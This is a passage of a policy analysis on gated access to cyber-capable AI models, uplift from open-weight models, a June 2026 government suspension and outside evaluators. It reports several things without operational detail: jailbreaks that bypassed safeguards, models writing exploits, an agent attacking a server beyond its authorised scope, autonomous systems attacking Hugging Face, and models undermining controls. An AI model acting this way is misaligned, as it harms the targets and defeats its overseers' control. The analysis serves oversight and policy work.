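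These figures measure usefulness, not safety. The total would be the same if an employee at one partner had secretly sold ten of the 10,000 flaws to criminals. The benefit also depends on repairs. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A partner's list of unpatched flaws is worth stealing, so OpenAI's count of repaired flaws measures benefit better than a count of discoveries.

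### Stolen accounts and mistaken approvals

An identity check shows who opened an account, but someone else may use it later. A thief who takes over a trusted account also gains its reputation, so an account with a longer and cleaner record is more useful to steal. An employee can also misuse an account without stealing it.

Both companies have tightened account security in response. OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to adopt hardware security keys from 1 September, so that nobody can log in with a stolen password alone. It also accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. Anthropic caps the number of users in its two higher tiers and requires background checks, company accounts and organisation-controlled devices. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived access keys.

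Anthropic's own systems can enforce the user caps and the rules on keys. The organisation itself attests to its background checks and device controls, which is weaker evidence because an applicant can overstate its own security. These measures also do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the model. To catch such misuse, a developer needs to monitor use, which zero-retention agreements make harder.

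Verification can also go wrong. In August OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited users to reapply if they had received an email asking them to. Its help page does not say how many accounts were affected, how long they had access or whether anyone misused them. Ordinary applicants who failed verification could not retry or appeal, so an error could shut out honest users as well as admit people who should not have access.

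Vetted users differ from the public however accurate the identity checks are, so their good behaviour is limited evidence for a general release. Identity checks also don't control what the model does on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which a model acts against its user's intentions. For example, an honest penetration tester could authorise an AI agent to attack one server and find that it has attacked another. OpenAI therefore advises customers to isolate such agents from sensitive systems and monitor their actions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes that model as trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

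### Large organisations and independent defenders

Vetting tends to favour organisations that are easy to verify. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argued that vetting protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. Independent maintainers may then have to handle a large number of flaws found by other people's AI tools.

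The list of early participants gives the complaint some support. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up by mid-April, eight of them banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. It also listed grants to smaller specialists such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits, part of a $10 million programme of credits. OpenAI had also given free security scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

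Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing. Independent maintainers can now apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, without an expensive contract. The evidence rules for small testing firms are demanding but achievable.

These replies address the complaint about cost better than the complaint about status. A subsidy does not let an independent researcher into Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, which accept applications only from organisations. A bank's security team may therefore get help that is unavailable to an independent researcher who maintains a widely used program and needs to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. The companies have a reason for this rule, since an organisation can vet its staff and supervise their work, but the rule does not take the researcher's own record into account.

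### The evidence behind each expansion

When OpenAI launched the pilot in February, it said the programme would develop according to what it learned from early participants. In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of people and said its safeguards were sufficient for broad release of its current models. The announcement gave no figures on how the early participants had behaved. In May, OpenAI reported promising early work with GPT-5.5-Cyber, again without figures on misuse.

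More evidence supported the August expansion, most of it about usefulness. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had complained about refusals, and GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6-Cyber's abilities and judged them below its "Critical" threshold. It did not report how many Daybreak users it had flagged or removed, and it promised a later system card with further evaluations.

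Anthropic's June announcement likewise gave the number of flaws found and the reasons for hurrying, but no figures on misuse by the first partners. The company's original promise to report publicly on Glasswing within 90 days covered lessons learned and flaws fixed, but did not mention members' conduct. The October notice that introduced the three tiers explained who could apply and what they would get, but not what experience with the earlier single tier had shown.

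Both companies may have better evidence than they published, since they see safety flags and account suspensions. Publishing some details could help attackers, but totals would reveal little. A developer could publish how many accounts it approved, how many it investigated, how many cases of misuse or theft it confirmed, and how long each took to detect. It would also need to say what share of use it could monitor, because a count of ten confirmed cases is more likely to be complete if it reviewed all traffic than if half its customers had zero data retention.

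Without such figures, outsiders can judge the expansions only by the conditions attached to them, and those sometimes took effect after access had widened. In May OpenAI said it expected to broaden access as verification and misuse monitoring improved. In August it offered approved users a model that completed 95% of its most advanced test requests. The hardware-key requirement was three weeks away, and the improved monitoring was due "in the coming weeks".

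## The view that risk should be measured against what attackers already have

Blocking a request prevents harm only if the person cannot get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a criminal asks Fable 5 to find the flaws in a company's software, and the classifiers block the request. If a free model can find the same flaws, the criminal loses perhaps an hour. The classifiers also block the company's own security team, which may lose more time if its employer forbids the free model. People who hold this view would judge each restriction by uplift, meaning how much the restricted model adds to what attackers can already do, and would relax the restriction as the tools available to attackers improve.

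The argument is strongest when the alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer of such a model cannot monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Once an open-weight model can do a dangerous task, attackers have that ability permanently. Restricting a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private, then does little more than inconvenience them. Restricting it may even make them harder to catch, because an attacker who uses Claude usually leaves logs that Anthropic can search, while one who runs a downloaded model does not. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worried most about criminals who run such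 models privately and direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of an attack.

Anthropic already applies this reasoning to the search for software flaws. Under the rules it published after Fable 5's return in July, it treats this work as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws, and high-risk otherwise. It reasons that defenders gain more than attackers when a model finds flaws that many other models can also find. Anthropic does not extend the rule to ransomware, which it blocks even if many other tools can write it. This is sensible, because honest users lose very little from a block on ransomware, so even a small uplift to attackers justifies one.

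A developer could measure uplift directly by giving the best open-weight model a sample of the requests its filter recently blocked, then asking experts how many of the answers would help an attacker. If nearly all of them would, the filter is denying attackers very little. The published evidence is less direct and comes mostly from comparing models on standard tests.

### How far open-weight models trail

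AISI and the research group Epoch AI have published estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI lists its estimates on a page called *Open-weight models*.

| Published | Organisation | Ability compared | Open models trailed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
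| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its measure open models were catching up. Epoch AI's October figure looks like a reversal because the two organisations count differently. AISI counts the months between the releases of an open model and the closed model it matches, while Epoch AI counted back from October. The best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was therefore only about five months behind when it came out.

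The size of the gap also depends on the test. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the previous version, on 70 short tasks that each required a specific skill, and the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also asked models to carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks. In one attack, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks, but a long attack is closer to what a criminal would attempt. The simulated networks had no defenders, so this test also leaves out much of the difficulty of a real break-in.

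Other errors could make the gap look too small or too large. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If the same were true in cybersecurity, a measured gap of six months might be closer to a year. But people who run private tests often reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and so exaggerate the gap. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

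These comparisons also go out of date quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out in June. CAISI later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, outperformed it, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. A developer that measured uplift in June would have needed to repeat the measurement twice by September.

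Some commentators claimed too early that freely available models had caught up with closed ones. Uren (2026) made this claim on 26 June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found it less capable than Claude Opus 4.8, which was already on general release, and well below the strongest closed American models.

### How large a jump Mythos was

Uplift also depends on how far ahead the restricted model was at the start. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and puts Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics who pointed out that the two models scored about the same were relying on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and others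 on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits flaws it has been told about. The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered Glasswing members up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

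On the uplift view, these findings justify letting the public use a model to search for flaws, which older models could already do well, while keeping exploit writing restricted. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5.1 in September.

By then an open-weight model was approaching Mythos Preview at writing exploits too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, concluded that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The two models are further apart on Epoch AI's index, where Mythos Preview scores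 165 and GLM-5.3 scores 160, though Epoch AI warns that some scores rest on only a few tests.

If the scores of 50 and 56 are taken at face value, blocking exploits of the kind Mythos Preview could write in April now denies attackers little. But those scores are not enough to decide what Anthropic should do with its current models, because by October the best closed models scored 171 on the same index. Unrestricted access to them could still give an attacker something that GLM-5.3 cannot.

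### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over a case that depended on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what attackers already have. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several software flaws and one demonstration of an exploit. The government learned of their report within three days of the model's release.

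On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

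The government gave only general reasons for the directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its letter cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. None of these accounts includes an official estimate of how much the bypass would have helped an attacker.

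Anthropic objected that the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. It said on 12 June that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It did not think a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

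Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. This is strong evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone might have used it on harder targets that Haiku 4.5 could not handle. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos, but it published no details of how it tested this.

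The government had some reason to be cautious before those results came in. If a filter fails in one place within three days, nobody yet knows where else it will fail, and a short suspension gives investigators time to find out. But the order was poorly suited to that purpose. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted and didn't need a bypass. Either the government was worried about more than Amazon's report, or it had not considered the two versions separately. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, called the move "simply cartoonish", according to a column by the law firm Steptoe.

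Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the rest, the model might give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws. By Anthropic's own evidence, the extra false positives inconvenienced honest programmers without taking much away from attackers. The classifier may still have been worth adding if Fable 5 could not have returned without it, or if the technique would have worked on something more dangerous.

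According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of both the old and new safeguards, which makes it harder to argue that Fable 5 became safe to restore because of the new classifier.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, to a group that Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but that does not explain what evidence had changed officials' minds.

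When the models returned, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Steptoe called these commitments the conditions of Fable 5's return, while Anthropic presented them as an extension of work it was already doing. They should help the government learn about the next bypass sooner, but they don't include an agreed level of uplift at which it would suspend a model again.

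### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began work on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, and published an early draft after Fable 5's return. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
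| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | The model does expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

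Assessors add the four scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain, or uplift, counts for more than the other axes. If a jailbreak scores zero on it, the assessors stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass, its starting level would have been CJS-0.

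Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick way to fix it, or because attackers could combine it with another jailbreak. This rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result. It protects less against mistakes in the original scores, since a developer that wrongly scores the capability gain as zero gets the lowest level without having to adjust the result.

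Anthropic illustrates the role of the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, both the capability gain and the severity would have been high. If someone did the same today, the level would be CJS-0, because attackers can already find Log4Shell with any security scanner. The ban on lowering a score therefore applies to a single assessment, and a later one can start from a different baseline.

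The draft does not fully specify which tools belong in the baseline. It mentions scanners, public exploit kits and comparable publicly available resources. It is doubtful whether a closed model belongs in the baseline for a task it refuses, because an attacker would have to jailbreak that model too. A model such as GPT-5.5-Cyber should not count, because only approved users can access it. If assessors include everything that any model can do, they will underestimate how much a jailbreak helps an ordinary criminal.

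### Circular comparisons and total harm

Developers that measure their models' risks against each other's models can all loosen their restrictions together. In its June statement, Anthropic described the risks of Fable 5, with safeguards, as comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. A competitor could now say the same of its own next model and cite Fable 5. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that while Fable 5 was suspended, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable, and that it outperformed Mythos 5 on important tests. There is no sign that Anthropic's argument prompted this, and only vetted users benefited. But if each company counted the other's latest release as something attackers already had, neither would ever find much uplift in its own.

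Developers could avoid this circle by counting only tools that nobody can take back, chiefly open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic can tighten access again if they loosen it too far, but nobody can recall GLM-5.3. However, the least cautious open-weight developer would then set the standard for everyone. Z.ai did show some caution, delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work and giving selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their most capable cyber models. Under a strict uplift rule, the delay would have given closed developers only two more weeks before they needed to reconsider their own restrictions.

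Small steps can also add up to a large change. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March, Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Under a hypothetical rule that treats any gain of less than ten points as minor, a developer would have approved both steps, although the total rise was 14 points. The index measures ability rather than harm, but any rule that compares a model only with its immediate predecessors has this weakness. A developer can correct for this by also comparing each model with what attackers could do at a fixed date, such as the start of 2026.

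The most serious difficulty is that uplift measures how much a model adds to what attackers can already do, not the total harm the public suffers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A victim would only have to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords. A closed model that could do the same would add little for an attacker who already runs GLM-5.3, so a developer following the uplift rule might let its model build such attacks just as they became more common.

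Supporters of the rule can answer that blocking Fable 5 would not stop anyone from using GLM-5.3 against Firefox, whereas delivering fixes to users faster would, and that defenders could use strong models to find and repair flaws sooner. This is a good answer for attackers who can run GLM-5.3 or pay someone who can, but it is less convincing for beginners. If 100 criminal groups can operate the open model well, and 10,000 people could get the same result by typing a request into a popular chatbot, unblocking the chatbot adds many new attackers even though it adds no new ability. A developer therefore has to consider who already has the help, as well as whether it exists. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

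The total harm from open-weight models is hard to observe. Blanco cites a finding by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that by 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open models. The finding offers limited reassurance, because a criminal who runs the model privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and the victim may never learn which model, if any, the attacker used.

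## The view that outside bodies should collect the evidence

Restricting a model costs its developer money. Each honest request that a filter blocks gives a customer a reason to try a rival's model, and the developer loses a sale whenever a security team fails vetting. A developer that judges its own evidence therefore profits from concluding that wider access is safe, while other people bear most of the harm if it is wrong.

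Having the developer collect the evidence can bias it even if everyone involved is honest. The developer chooses which figures to collect, how much proof it needs before it calls a case misuse, and what to publish. Suppose it has flagged 200 accounts in its trusted access programme. It might confirm five cases of misuse if it counts only the accounts it can link to a real attack, or 40 if it counts every account whose requests had no plausible honest purpose. Both counts are defensible, but a company about to expand the programme has a reason to prefer the lower one.

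The companies' disclosures so far fit this worry. Anthropic gave no miss rate for its looser biology filter, and neither it nor OpenAI gave misuse figures when they expanded their cybersecurity programmes.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes two further weaknesses of self-evaluation. A company's own testers look for failures they can imagine, and they do most of their testing before release, but attackers keep changing their methods afterwards. Outside testers can help with the first problem. For example, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

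An outside body can also combine evidence from several AI companies. A criminal might use Claude to study a company's network, ChatGPT to write a convincing email to its staff, and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 to build the exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI would each see a fragment that looks harmless. A body that received reports from both of them and from the victim would be much more likely to recognise the attack.

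Williams and Scurrell cite aviation, medicines and financial auditing as industries in which the law does not let the seller be the only judge. Drug manufacturers still collect most of the reports, but they must pass on serious ones and do not make the final judgment about what the reports mean. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would still gather most of the data, because they have the logs, but they would have to give it to someone with no product to sell.

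### The Stanford reporting proposal

A team at Stanford University has worked out how such a rule might operate. In a 2025 paper, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose that government agencies collect adverse-event reports about AI, much as the FDA does for drugs. They drew on 21 studies of existing reporting systems and compared 11 systems in health, transport and digital safety. Anyone who designs a system, they write, has to settle six things:

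- which events people must or may report;
- what information a report contains and how people submit it;
- who reports;
- how quickly they report;
- who receives the information and how they use it;
- what penalties and protections encourage people to comply.

Their main recommendation is to combine compulsory and voluntary reports. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour by a model. Users, and companies that build products on the model, could report anything else. Under such a scheme, Anthropic might have to report that an approved user had used Mythos 5 to break into a water company's systems. A penetration tester who saw the model scan a server outside the agreed limits could report it voluntarily.

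The compulsory list is short because broad criteria produce many trivial or inconsistent reports, which hide the serious ones. The FDA began its Sentinel System with a few narrowly defined events and added more as the system matured. Gailmard and colleagues want agencies to review the list regularly so that unforeseen kinds of harm do not go unreported for years. They cite a one-day limit for reporting crashes of automated vehicles and a 72-hour limit for reporting serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but they do not propose a deadline for AI reports.

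Gailmard and colleagues also draw on medicine to argue that researchers should have access to anonymised AI reports. In 1998, academic researchers in the United States started the RADAR project to investigate drug reactions independently. They identified harms from cancer drugs and anticoagulants that trials and routine reporting had missed, and their work led the FDA to change labels. All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public at least some data.

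The lesson from aviation is to separate reporting from punishment. NASA, the US space agency, works with the aviation regulator to run a confidential reporting system for near misses. Pilots who report mistakes get protection from some penalties, including licence suspension. Gailmard and colleagues suggest similar protection for AI companies that report promptly, unless they were wilfully negligent. Without that exception, a developer could ignore an obvious danger and then escape the consequences by reporting the result.

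Government can get expertise it lacks from outside bodies, as the US did in cybersecurity. After the Morris worm disrupted computers across the early internet in 1988, the Defense Department's research agency worked with Carnegie Mellon University to set up a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. Researchers can now report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before they publish.

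Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that AI reports, like drug reports, would lack a denominator, meaning a figure for total use. AI developers know how much people use their models, so a reporting rule could require them to supply that figure too. The proposal aims to inform regulation in general and does not set a number of reports at which a developer must restrict a model.

### Reporting duties in law

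The European Union and two American states have written reporting duties for advanced models into law, and three of the four sets of rules below already apply.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | Duty applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
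| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it, to the same bodies | The same, plus serious security breaches such as theft of a model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
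| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to a new state office | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These reporting duties mostly begin after serious harm, which is late for deciding whether to widen access. SB 53 covers deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If a criminal used a restricted model to attack one clinic and injured one patient, California might not require the developer to report it.

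The reporting rules cover few near misses. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. But that provision concerns the model's own behaviour, so the law would normally not cover a jailbreak that a researcher discovers before any criminal does, or the Amazon bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June. The EU code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that has already happened.

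None of the reporting duties requires a developer to narrow access after an incident. The EU Act separately allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines if the provider does not comply. In California, a developer could report an incident on time and leave access unchanged.

The laws have not yet produced a useful public count of AI incidents. California's office must publish anonymised annual summaries starting in January 2027, and the EU Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives. The best-known totals come from Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell call such figures severe underestimates, partly because the legal thresholds for reporting are so high. The totals also cover all kinds of AI, so they are little help in deciding whether to widen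 access to one restricted model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A reporting law depends on someone noticing an event, but an evaluator who works inside the company can look for trouble before anyone reports it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise that month, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

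Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, explains that evaluators can examine information the company cannot make public because it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic began with METR, six of whose employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls within them.

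Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic may redact categories of information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic a reason not to abuse its power to redact.

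On 5 November, METR published its first major results, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. For that assessment, it had the right to redact anything that was not already public, a broader power than the one it described in October. Redaction mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

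A reader of the November assessment therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR does not always agree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who had seen only the public version of Anthropic's report would have found that hard to judge.

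OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect it.
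- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read transcripts, safety documents and the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its complete findings will go to a safety committee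 of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo's terms also limit what it can do with information from OpenAI staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. NPR reports that Apollo must also involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

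EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models act against users. If Apollo finds no such behaviour, readers will need to know whether it was able to look in the right places.

The work of OpenAI's assessors also has little bearing on who should get access. Their first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and none of their announced tasks includes checking how OpenAI's approved cybersecurity customers behave. METR's published work at Anthropic has also focused on the company's internal development. Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as well. An evaluator with the right access could answer questions that earlier expansions left open. It could take a random sample of the biology requests that Fable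 5's filter let through, have experts look for dangerous ones, and publish the percentage they found. It could also count confirmed cases of misuse among trusted users without naming anyone.

### Limits of outside evidence

Outside bodies have far fewer people than the companies they examine. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team that size can study one question well but cannot monitor every customer. Government bodies have also had limited resources. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon had put $4 billion into Anthropic alone.

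An evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may also be less independent than it looks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), METR guards against the most direct conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their employees. Friendships are harder to rule out in a small field. A law that guaranteed access would address the complaint about authority better than any rule on donations. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

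Even a well-staffed evaluator cannot review past conversations from a customer with zero data retention. Outside checks help much more when a company has evidence it hasn't published than when it never collected any.

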